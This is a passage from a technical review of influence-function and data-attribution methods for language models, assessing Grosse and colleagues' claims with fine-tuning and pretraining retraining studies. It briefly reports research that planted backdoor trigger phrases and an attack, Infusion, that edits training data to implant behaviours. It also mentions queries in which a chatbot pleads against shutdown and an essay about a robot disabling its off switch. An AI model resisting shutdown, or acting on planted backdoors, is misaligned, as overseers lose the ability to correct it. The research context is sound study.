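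Suppose there are four subsets. Ranked by predicted effect they are 1, 2, 3, 4, and ranked by actual effect the same subsets are 2, 1, 3, 4. The differences in rank $d$ are −1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. With $n=4$ subsets,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15} = 0.8$$

This is weak evidence, because a random guess would score at least 0.8 one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orderings do). A real test needs many more subsets, and each one requires a training run.

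The LDS has two limits. First, it uses only ranks, so a method that exaggerated every effect a thousandfold could still score a perfect 1, and a good LDS would not justify reading an influence score of 0.1 as a 10 percent rise in probability. Second, the subsets are random, so each contains much the same mixture of data, and the differences between them come from thousands of small effects. The published findings about language models rest on the few highest-scoring documents, which a method could in principle find correctly while getting the small effects wrong.

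### Fine-tuning: finding examples with a known effect

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. They compared three gradient-based methods (LiSSA, a faster estimator called DataInf, and the plain dot product of gradients) with RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar their internal representations in the model are to the query's.

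The team ran three tasks, and in each they decided in advance which training examples ought to be the most influential. In one, they mixed 20 harmful examples into benign data. In another, the right answers were training examples of the same class as the query, such as sentences expressing the same emotion. These are the results for Llama 2, where accuracy measures how often a method picks out a right example as the most influential:

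| Task | Accuracy by chance | Three gradient-based methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples among 40 | 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Same emotion, out of five | about 20% | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same sentence transformation, out of ten | about 10% | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Same kind of arithmetic, out of ten | about 10% | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |

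In the third task, the researchers hid phrases in the training data that triggered bad behavior in the model, then used each method to look for the training examples with the same trigger as the query. With one trigger, the gradient-based methods were right 72 to 73 percent of the time on Llama 2. With five triggers, they were right 26 to 43 percent of the time, while RepSim was right every time.

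Li and colleagues tested only part of this by retraining. Their fine-tuning showed that the harmful examples mattered as a group. Llama 2 complied with 0.48 percent of harmful requests after benign fine-tuning and 90.48 percent after fine-tuning on the mixture. They also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method had selected for the emotion, sentence and arithmetic tasks. On the first two tasks, the models trained on RepSim's selections did better. But the group result does not prove that each harmful example has a larger effect than every benign one, which is an assumption behind the accuracy figures.

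The team proposed three causes for the failures, and they are not equally convincing.

- **Approximation error.** With damping $\lambda$, the inverse of $\mathbf{H}+\lambda\mathbf{I}$ is close to $\mathbf{I}/\lambda$ when most directions have almost no curvature, so the influence score collapses into a plain dot product of gradients. This would explain why LiSSA's figures were nearly identical to the dot product's. It holds only in directions where the curvature is small compared with $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, a direction with curvature 1 gets a multiplier of 0.9, far from the 10 that $\mathbf{I}/\lambda$ would give.
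- **Uncertain convergence.** The formula assumes a fully trained model, and the accuracy of the gradient-based methods moved up and down from checkpoint to checkpoint as fine-tuning went on, while RepSim's stayed high.
- **Parameter changes are a poor guide to behavior.** Benign and harmful fine-tuning each moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but had opposite results for safety. This objection is weaker than the other two. An influence score depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length, so two shifts of equal length can have very different scores.

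In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested EK-FAC, the estimator Grosse and colleagues used, which was missing from Li and colleagues' tests. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on made-up facts that no pretraining document could have taught it, such as that a new function `f2` always returns the value `v2`. The benchmark, called CATT, tests whether a method can find the documents that teach a fact when the query uses wording that appears in none of them.

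With 50 facts and one document per fact, EK-FAC found the right document 70 percent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it ranked 45 percent of the right documents in its top 50. Between the same two tests, the score of TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, fell from about 90 percent to under 10 percent. Adding distractor documents, which copied the format of the query but contained irrelevant information, lowered EK-FAC's results and cut TRAK's to almost zero. On a harder task with made-up rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method passed 32 percent. BM25, a text search that uses no model, did well throughout because the made-up names and attributes are distinctive.

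Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss equals $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A token predicted with probability 0.99 therefore gets only 1 percent of the weight it would get with log-odds, even if it states the fact. Using log-odds gradients and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

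Yu and colleagues ran retraining tests on FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing benchmark. The log-odds change alone improved the results of TRAK, EK-FAC and the plain dot product by up to 4.9 times. A gain that large means the standard scores had missed much of what mattered for retraining.

However, a low score for a document in CATT can be correct. Deleting one of 50 documents that contain the same fact may barely change the model, but methods do better on the benchmark when they find all 50.

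Attribution methods also disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on seven models fine-tuned with LoRA, across five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately on how to rank the training data, but methods of different types agreed little. The study included no retraining, so it does not show which type is right, but it does show that a list of the ten most influential training examples depends on the method used.

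### Fine-tuning: deleting, repeating and rewriting examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of EK-FAC rankings in fine-tuning. They studied abstention, when a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They measured influence on 300 such questions in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Then they selected the 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data with the most positive scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 2.5 percent with the most negative scores, which should discourage it.

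For each model, the team deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, then fine-tuned again from the same starting point with the same data order. They did the same with random examples. If the scores were right, doubling the weight of the positive examples or deleting the negative ones should have made the models abstain more often. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and the modified runs did not reliably beat the unmodified one. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either.

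The team then kept the selected instructions but rewrote the responses to teach the model either to abstain or to answer. This worked much better. Abstention rose or fell as intended, by much more than when the team rewrote random examples, and the effects lasted. The selected examples also had larger effects than examples chosen by other methods, and the team saw a similar contrast for refusing unsafe requests.

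Rewriting is evidence that the ranking finds examples relevant to the behavior, but, as Luo and colleagues point out, it does not test the influence score, because the new response has a different gradient from the old one. One of the top-ranked examples asks for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, and teaching a model to decline or answer that question would plausibly affect how it treats other unanswerable ones. So the ranking can be useful for choosing what to edit and still be a poor guide to what happens when the same text is removed.

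Infusion, an attack published by Rosser and colleagues in 2026, also edits training examples chosen with influence functions, in order to plant a behavior. According to Luo and colleagues, the attack changed behavior reliably only in image models, and its effects on transformers and language models faded with longer training.

### Following the whole training run

An influence function uses only the finished model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead differentiates through every update of the training run.

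A model with one parameter shows the idea. Let it start at 0 and take two gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.25, first on the number 4 and then on the number 6, with the same squared loss as before. Give the examples weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, both equal to 1 in normal training. Then

$$\theta_1 = 2w_1,\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1+\tfrac12 w_2(6-\theta_1)$$

so the parameter moves to 2 and then to 4. Working backwards, the final value changes at a rate of 2 per unit of $w_2$. The first example also moved the parameter at a rate of 2, but the second step halves any difference that exists before it, so only 1 is left at the end. The method therefore predicts that deleting the first example gives a final value of 3 and that deleting the second gives 2. Both are exactly right. The formula for influence at the end of training cannot represent this, because it has no record of the order in which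 the model saw its data.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method, MAGIC, with the LDS. They fixed the random starting point and the order of the data, so that only the missing examples could make a retrained model differ from the original. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, on instruction-following data with LoRA and predicted its loss on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With a random 1 percent of the data dropped, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the baselines, EK-FAC and TRAK, did no better than random guessing. For an image classifier trained from scratch, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored 0.25. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly. The predictions from EK-FAC and TRAK were of the wrong order of magnitude, and the team had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

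This is strong evidence against taking EK-FAC scores literally in fine-tuning. The test is demanding, though, because dropping a random 1 percent of a general instruction dataset changes the loss on an unrelated exam question only slightly, and EK-FAC was not designed to follow the details of a single training run.

MAGIC passes backwards through the whole training run for each query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the 29 published queries of Grosse and colleagues, that would mean 87 to 145 times the computation used to train the 52-billion-parameter model. EK-FAC's computation stays roughly constant as queries are added. MAGIC also requires a smooth training process, in which a small change in the weights of the data makes only a small change in the result. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom often get around this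 by using the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, which ignores the data seen before then.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by combining queries. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass over a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the queries' influence scores. A few well-chosen combinations can therefore approximate the scores for many queries. With equal computation, this method outperformed the alternatives on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters, which is far smaller than the models in the studies discussed here.

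SOURCE, which Bae and Grosse published with two co-authors in 2024, approximates the calculation that MAGIC carries out exactly, and uses less compute. Yu and colleagues tested it, among other methods, on made-up facts, and it found less than 35 percent of the right documents on either task. Those tests did not involve retraining, so they did not measure how well SOURCE predicts the effect of removing data.

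### Pretraining: what happens when text is removed

Removal tests in pretraining are rarer because each one requires training a model from scratch, or at least from an early checkpoint. Researchers have therefore used small models.

Influence scores can explain things other than a completion's log-probability. Kowal and colleagues (2026) score a concept instead of the loss. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) scored the strength of single attention heads, including induction heads, in open Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used EK-FAC, restricted to the parameters of the head in question, and scored all of the data from the part of training when the heads form.

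Then they retrained with the same settings and random seeds, but ignored the gradients of the highest-scoring samples, up to 10 percent of the total. The heads formed later or more weakly, whereas ignoring the same number of random samples had a negligible effect. Repeating the high-scoring samples made the heads form sooner. Many of these samples were highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML code.

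This is the best evidence here that influence scores can predict the effects of changing pretraining data. The induction heads eventually reached similar strength whether the high-scoring samples had been removed or repeated, although the team calls those samples necessary. The heads also strengthened when the team ignored a random 95 percent of the samples. The high-scoring text seems to affect how quickly the heads strengthen, while the ability comes from the data as a whole. The calculation differed from that of Grosse and colleagues, who left out the attention layers and scored only finished models. For 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, the team only inspected the top samples and did no retraining.

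Removing whole documents was much less effective in Coalson and colleagues' (2025) experiment on toxic language, which *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes. Coalson's team pretrained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to rank the documents by their influence on toxic completions. Removing the top 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but noticeably worsened the model's general language ability.

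The document scores had mixed together common function words that the queries and documents shared, odd tokens in harmless text, and passages that were actually toxic. The researchers then subtracted the influence on non-toxic queries, looked for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, and penalized only those tokens, about 2 percent of the total, during pretraining. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to 1 billion parameters, without a large loss of fluency. The influence scores contained useful information, but the document ranking, which researchers usually read, was a poor guide to it.

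Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on 2 million tokens of literature. For each of four generated passages, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked training samples, at most 0.6 percent of the data, and retrained the model. They compared rankings from BM25, an embedding search, TrackStar (a scalable relative of influence functions) and their own method. Their method takes a few training steps on the generated passage, then a few in the opposite direction, and ranks training samples by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models. Removing the samples it ranked highest consistently hurt the model's prediction of the passage the most. The test was small, with only four passages, and the researchers had designed the method that did best.

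None of these experiments changed the pretraining data of a model with more than about 1 billion parameters, roughly a fiftieth the size of the largest model Grosse and colleagues studied.

### Noise between runs, and effects that belong to groups

Two training runs on identical data give different models if the random starting point or the order of the data differs. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of any prediction $\hat f$ into two parts, where $f$ is the result of retraining:

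$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

The first part depends on the method. The second is the variance between runs, and no method based on data alone can remove it.

For single documents, this variance can easily be larger than the effect. Suppose that a completion's log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that deleting one document changes it by 0.001. To measure that change with a standard error half its size, a researcher would need 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it. Fixing the random seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, removes the noise, but the result then applies to one run and may not hold for the next model trained on the same data. Claims about how larger models generalize are supposed to hold for more than one run.

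The effect of removing a large group is easier to see but harder to predict from individual scores. In the two-step example, the scores predict that deleting both examples gives $4-1-2=1$, but the parameter actually stays at 0, because the second example's effect depends on where the first one left the model. Bae and colleagues found that linearization error rose sharply as they removed more of the data, and the warm-start gap also grew. MAGIC's LDS also fell when Ilyas and Engstrom dropped 20 percent of the data instead of 1 percent, even though its scores were almost perfect for small changes. The claims about abstraction, procedures and shutdown concern whole kinds of text, so even an exact score for every document would not settle them.

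### Is retraining the wrong test?

Bae and colleagues responded to the criticism that influence functions are fragile by arguing that they accurately estimate the PBRF, which differs from the effect of retraining. On this view, a poor match with single-document retraining doesn't show that influence functions are inaccurate. Bae and colleagues also found the PBRF good enough for practical uses such as finding mislabeled examples.

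Defenders of influence functions are right that the noise between training runs is enough to make retraining without a single document a bad test for a large model. Some of the early evidence against influence functions depended on that test. By their argument, the scores should do better in tests that avoid the problem, but in fine-tuning they mostly have not. Luo and colleagues removed whole groups of training examples, kept the order of the data fixed, and compared the results with those for random groups. Even then, EK-FAC's rankings had no reliable advantage over random selection.

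The results from MAGIC further weaken the defence that retraining is too erratic to predict from scores for individual examples. MAGIC predicted the effects of retraining with the same kind of additive score that EK-FAC produces. So EK-FAC failed in those tests because of what its formula leaves out about the training run, at least when the run is smooth and the seed is fixed.

Influence scores can also be tested on something closer to what they are meant to predict, which is how the finished model would respond to a little more training on a given text. In a test called tail-patch, Berdoz and colleagues took one training step on a method's top-ranked samples and measured how much the probability of the query passage changed, in either direction. For a model trained on Wikipedia text, the average change with ten samples was 77.7 percent for their own method, 57.0 percent for BM25, 8.9 percent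 for TrackStar and 8.8 percent for random samples. TrackStar therefore did no better than chance on a test that should have suited it. However, the team left out one of TrackStar's curvature corrections, and TrackStar is not EK-FAC, so this result does not apply directly to the scores of Grosse and colleagues.

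## Do larger models draw on more abstract training documents?

Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models draw on more abstract training documents. When they ran the same query on models of different sizes, the top-ranked passages for the smallest model mostly shared words with the query, while those for the largest model shared its theme, structure or method, often with few words in common. They called this one of their most consistent patterns. The rankings do differ in the published examples, but they are only indirect evidence of how the models learned.

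### The same query on a small and a large model

In one query, a user told the assistant that it had separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, and asked whether they should trade favors, with a slightly harmful answer now in return for a slightly unhelpful one later. The assistant refused, warning of "a race to the bottom". For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training passage was an argument about parody and misinformation that happens to contain the same phrase. For the 52-billion-parameter model, it was an explanation of how designers can keep an AI agent from doing damage while it explores, using a cleaning robot as an example.

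Another query was a word problem about a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The small model's passage came from a court case about whether steel clips should have stopped an elevator from falling. The large model's passage adds up the friends of four girls to explain why people tend to have fewer friends than their friends do.

One query was about binary search, a method of finding an item in a sorted list. The team replaced the program's variable names with letters such as A and B to avoid revealing the method. The small model's passage repeated the letters A, B and C. One of the large model's top passages was a binary search in a different programming language, with ordinary variable names. However, the small model's top 100 passages still included real code.

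The best-documented example is a joking exchange in which a user claimed to have a condition that makes the brain read every statement as its opposite, asked for false answers, and then asked who the prime minister of Canada was. The assistant named Justin Bieber and said he had made Nickelback the official government band and replaced hockey with ball-in-a-cup. For the small model, the 50 most influential training sequences all contained keywords from this reply. For the large model, the top 50 included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. The printed example describes a fictional scenario in which Scottish island villages negotiate their own trade deals after Brexit.

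Model size made little difference for the query "Inflation is often measured using", completed with "the Consumer Price Index", and both models' top passages contained the fact. Grosse and colleagues report that for simple factual queries, the top 100 sequences often contain the necessary information at every model size. So the claim that larger models draw on more abstract documents covers only some kinds of query. A factual query also can't separate matches in meaning from matches in wording, because a passage that states the fact will usually share the query's words.

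### English passages and translated queries

The team treated influence across languages as a further sign of abstraction. For each model size, it took the ten most influential English passages for two English queries, the plea against shutdown and the sentence about what water is made of. It then translated both queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English passages against the translations. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew gradually with model size.

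This result may be less independent of the other examples than it looks, although that is an inference from the set-up, not a finding of any study. Each model had a different set of ten passages. For the plea against shutdown, the small model's passages shared English words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query, and the Korean translation contains neither word. Passages that match English words would probably score poorly against Korean text, whether or not the small model could learn something about Korean from other English passages. The test also used only two queries.

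A training experiment gives better support for the idea. In *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models with 1.3, 3 and 13 billion parameters on tasks phrased as instructions, then tested them on unseen tasks in Korean and English. At 13 billion parameters, a model tuned on English tasks with cross-lingual templates did about as well on the Korean tasks as a model tuned on Korean ones. On the English tasks, the model tuned on Korean improved with size but did not catch up with the one tuned on English. The experiment concerns fine-tuning and measures task performance, not influence, but the researchers changed the training data and observed the result, which Grosse and colleagues did not do.

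### Other explanations for the pattern

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant larger than any of their four models wrote many of the completions. A large assistant can use words to which a small model assigns very low probability, such as "Nickelback" in a list of a prime minister's achievements. The probability of such a word has a lot of room to rise, so passages that contain it can score high on the small model for that reason alone. This is an inference from the influence formula, and nobody appears to have tested it.

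Suppose a joke contains one rare name and ten ordinary words that depend on its satirical tone. One training passage contains the name and raises its log-odds by 0.1. Another passage is satire without the name, and it raises the log-odds of each of the ten ordinary words by 0.005. Assume that both passages have exactly these effects in a small model and a large one. When the log-odds of a token rise slightly, its log-probability rises by $(1-p)$ times as much, where $p$ is its current probability. The scores are then:

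| Passage | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the rare name ($p=0.01$ in the small model, 0.9 in the large) | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 |
| Satire without the name ($p=0.5$ for each ordinary word in both) | 10 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 10 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.025 |

The passage with the name ranks first for the small model and the satire ranks first for the large one, even though both models respond to each passage in the same way. The models differ only in the probability they already assigned to the name.

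This explanation fits the Bieber joke well, because neither "Nickelback" nor "ball-in-a-cup" appears in the user's question. It fits the clips problem badly, because the question mentions clips and even a small model should find the word likely in the answer. Researchers could test the explanation by scoring completions that each model wrote itself, or by using a fixed set of correct answers.

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) suggests a related explanation, that a model well trained on good data has already learned the simpler features of text, so a ranking computed on the finished model reflects the higher-level features it still has to learn. In the paper's experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT2-XL mostly returned documents similar to the query in meaning or style. The matches for Pythia-1.4B were much worse, which the researchers attributed to the quality of its training data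 and the amount of training. GPT2-XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, so size cannot account for the gap between it and Pythia-1.4B.

If this hypothesis is right, the pattern that Grosse and colleagues found may reflect what each model had left to learn when training stopped, rather than which documents it had learned from. A large model could have learned about Nickelback from pages about the band early in training, and by the end those pages would have influence scores close to zero, as copies of the opening line of *Anna Karenina* did.

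The printed scores also shrink as models grow, which is what both explanations would predict:

| Query | Score at 810 million | Score at 52 billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between modules | 0.681 | 0.126 | 5 |
| Selling clips | 0.411 | 0.081 | 5 |
| Binary search | 0.149 | 0.015 | 10 |
| Bieber as prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 | 27 |
| Inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 | 2 |

Taken literally, the influence scores imply that one more copy of the Nickelback passage would make the whole joke 13 times as likely on the small model. On the large model, one more copy of the Scottish satire would make the joke 10 percent more likely, and one more copy of the Java program would raise the probability of the binary-search answer by 1.5 percent. The thematic passages the team printed therefore account for very little of the large model's answers, though a lower score does not make a passage less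 relevant.

Errors in the scores are another possible cause. Some of the irrelevant passages in the small model's lists may be noise rather than evidence of word matching, and the text about German politics almost certainly was noise. Linearization error also fell as models got wider in Bae and colleagues' tests. If scores are more accurate in larger models, their lists will look more sensible even if small and large models learn in the same way. This explanation is also an inference, and the extra approximation the team needed at 52 billion parameters would make scores less accurate at that size.

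Finally, the team chose which passages to print, not always picking the top-ranked one, and judged how abstract they were by reading them. This concern is partly addressed, because the finding about the Bieber joke covers 50 sequences per model and the crowdworkers' answers for the babysitter problem also favored the large model. But a reader can find a common theme in almost any two texts. Counting shared keywords for all 29 queries at each model size would have quantified the claim.

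### Evidence from other model families

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) always used the correct answer as the completion, which avoided the problem of completions written by a larger model. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same 160 billion tokens of web text. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country Carleton College is in, they used their method, TrackStar, to rank 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and checked whether the top ten stated the fact.

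Larger models trained on more tokens gave more relevant results, on a measure that did not rely on subjective judgment: their influential sentences were more likely to state the fact. This does not show greater abstraction, because a sentence that states a fact shares names with the query. The text search BM25 was still better at finding sentences that stated the fact, although training the 8-billion-parameter model for one step on TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the answer more than training it on BM25's. Many of TrackStar's top passages did not contain the fact and instead supported general expectations, such as which names are common.

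Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, built ten training datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four with automatic selection methods, and trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on each. A dataset that helped or hurt the largest model on a given test generally did the same to a smaller one. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model, trained with 175 times less computation, correlated highly with those of the largest. The 40-million-parameter model predicted the largest model's results poorly on two of the six tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both ask factual questions.

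They also used scores from smaller models to choose pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model. Data chosen with any of the smaller models, down to 125 million parameters, gave much better results than random data on the two tests they tried. If small models learned only from shared words and large ones from shared themes, data chosen with the small models should have helped the large one less. However, the largest model in this study is smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues used, so the study doesn't show what happens between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Two models could also respond similarly to a switch from web pages to Wikipedia while learning from different pages within each source.

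Studies of open model families do not settle whether larger models draw on more abstract training documents. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers six sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and reports broadly consistent findings across them. But it measures influence without a query, so it cannot show whether influential text shares a query's words or its theme.

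In their work on induction heads, Chen and colleagues also used the high-scoring text from their smallest model, with 14 million parameters, to write programs that generate similar text. Adding the generated text to pretraining made the heads form sooner in that model and in larger Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters. For the larger OLMo-2 models, they only inspected the top samples, and reported linguistic and semantic patterns. Induction heads are also a simple mechanism, so results about them may not carry over to satire or arithmetic.

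### Removing a pattern and then looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the most controlled test of whether top-ranked documents contain what a model learned from. They removed every sentence with a certain property from a corpus, trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained, and kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For those queries, the removed sentences plausibly made the difference. They then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences for each query came from the removed set.

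The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts. Each grammatical query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one not:

- **Existential *there*.** "There are few cars" against "There are all cars".
- **Reflexives.** "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself".
- **Question order.** "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?", an example of what linguists call a wh-island effect.
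- **Negative polarity items.** These are words such as "anymore" that need a negative or similar context, as in "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore".

The team took its facts from BEAR, a benchmark of relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and used only those whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences of the corpus.

The team ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and on the incorrect one. It tested K-FAC, TrackStar and a plain gradient comparison on GPT-2-type models, each trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. To save computation, it scored a sample of about 5 million sentences. These are the results for the largest corpora:

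| Property removed | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, after removal | Top ten from removed set (best influence method) | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential *there* | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% | Lower |
| Question order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% | About the same |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus (public-domain and openly licensed text) | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
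| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was the best influence method for every grammatical pattern, and TrackStar was the best for facts. BM25, a word search, was perfect on reflexives because the two sentences in a pair differ in the reflexive itself, so it only had to find sentences with "himself". The influence scores contain information about what the models learned, since the removed sentences for any one fact made up a tiny share of the sample. Even so, for reflexives and facts, most of the top ten sentences were not among those removed.

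Most of the other influential sentences for the grammatical patterns were still related to those patterns. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to prefer "the boy hurt himself", although it contains no reflexive. For facts, the team sorted K-FAC's top ten Wikipedia sentences by type. Only 19 percent contained both names in the fact, while 66 percent contained just one, such as a sentence about Paris that does not mention France. Twenty-two percent, including some already counted, had no finite verb, as in a dateline with a city and a date. The team thinks its method of scaling the scores gives too much weight to single words in very short sentences.

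Grosse and colleagues ranked passages by their influence on one completion, without comparing it to an incorrect version. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked passages this way, their results for facts, question order and existential *there* barely changed, but they found far fewer of the removed sentences for reflexives and negative polarity items.

With more training data, K-FAC found fewer reflexive sentences and more sentences with related structures. For the other three patterns, the share of removed sentences changed little. Sindlinger and colleagues see this as consistent with the claim that larger models draw on more abstract text. But precision on reflexives fell, so it is hard to tell greater abstraction from a worse search.

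Another of their measurements bears more directly on abstraction. Among the influential sentences that did contain the pattern, the team counted how many used a different word of the same kind from the one in the query, such as "ever" for a query with "anymore":

| Pattern | 68 million tokens | 130 million | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential *there* | 8.1% | 5.3% | 4.6% | 11.3% |
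| Reflexives | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 24.0% | 23.6% | 14.7% | 17.4% |
| Question order | 6.1% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

Between the smallest and largest corpora, the share rose for two patterns and fell for two. None of the four rose steadily, though the figures for negative polarity items rest on only 216 to 326 sentences per column. At every scale, the influential sentences mostly contained the same word as the query. If abstraction grows with scale, these models were too small or trained too briefly to show this clearly.

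The experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of model size. The team used the same 125-million-parameter design for the three smaller corpora and a 356-million-parameter design for the largest, so the only increase in model size came with an increase in data. It trained each model with a single random seed, although the results are visibly noisy. With 68 million tokens, for example, removing the reflexives raised accuracy on them by 3.6 points. The filters also missed some sentences with the patterns. In a hand check, the question-order filter caught 62 percent of the sentences it should have caught, and 62 percent of the sentences it caught had the pattern.

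The team also applied K-FAC to compressed gradients. With 16 queries per pattern, rankings from Grosse and colleagues' query batching correlated only weakly to moderately with rankings from the compressed versions (0.20 to 0.75). Batching was never the most precise method, but it trailed the best by at most 6 points. The precision figures are therefore only a rough guide to how the 2023 scores would perform.

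Retraining studies suggest that even very small models can learn from indirectly related text. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and Mahowald (2024), who removed an unusual construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from the training text and found that models still learned it from related constructions. Patil and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion after filtering a range of grammatical patterns from 83 million words of Wikipedia. However, Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted invented words into the training text and found that models learned from direct examples of a pattern but not from indirect ones. If the positive results hold, a small model may have learned much more abstractly than its top-ranked list of word matches suggests.

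No published study appears to have tested whether larger models draw on more abstract documents by removing thematically related documents from the training data. A direct test would be to train models of at least two sizes on the same corpus, then retrain them once without the documents that share a query's theme but few of its words, and once without those that share its words but not its theme. Random removals of the same size would be the control. If Grosse and colleagues are right, removing the thematic documents should hurt the larger model more than the smaller one, and removing the word matches should do the reverse.

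### Middle layers and thematic matches

EK-FAC treats each layer separately, so an influence score can be split into a contribution from each layer. On the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues averaged these contributions over the top 500 sequences for each of 50 queries and found them spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest. For individual queries, the distribution depended on the type of query. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. For queries in which a chatbot plays a role, it was mainly in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest. The smallest model showed roughly the same pattern, but less consistently.

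The team then re-ranked the top 10,000 sequences for some queries using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the inflation query, the upper layers favored a passage on India's Consumer Price Index and the lower layers a report on the US index. The middle layers favored a list of economic indicators, such as consumer confidence and the trade deficit, that did not mention the Consumer Price Index. For a query in which a chatbot talks about superintelligent AI, the upper layers favored a passage on business management that shares the phrase "survive and thrive" with the chatbot's reply. The middle layers favored an essay about why a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch.

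Comparing layers avoids some of the problems with comparing model sizes, because the model and the completion stay the same. The evidence is still based on reading a few top passages, and the starting list of 10,000 came from scores over all the layers. Part of the result may also follow from the network's design, though this is an inference. The top layers turn internal representations into a choice of the next word, so their gradients are likely to depend closely on which word it is.

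Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, used retraining to test which layers give the best influence estimates. They corrupted part of the fine-tuning data for eight standard language-understanding tasks and scored the examples using different groups of layers. They then removed the 30 percent of examples ranked least useful and fine-tuned the model again, with ten random seeds for each set-up. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, the middle attention layers gave better estimates than the embedding layers (the lowest part of the network), which an earlier study had recommended.

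Grosse and colleagues left attention layers out of their calculation, so the two studies agree on where the useful layers are but examined different parameters. Vitel and Chhabra also measured whether the scores could find bad training examples. Their results support using the middle layers to estimate influence, but they did not test whether those layers respond to a passage's theme rather than its words.

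## Does mathematical reasoning rest on documents that demonstrate procedures?

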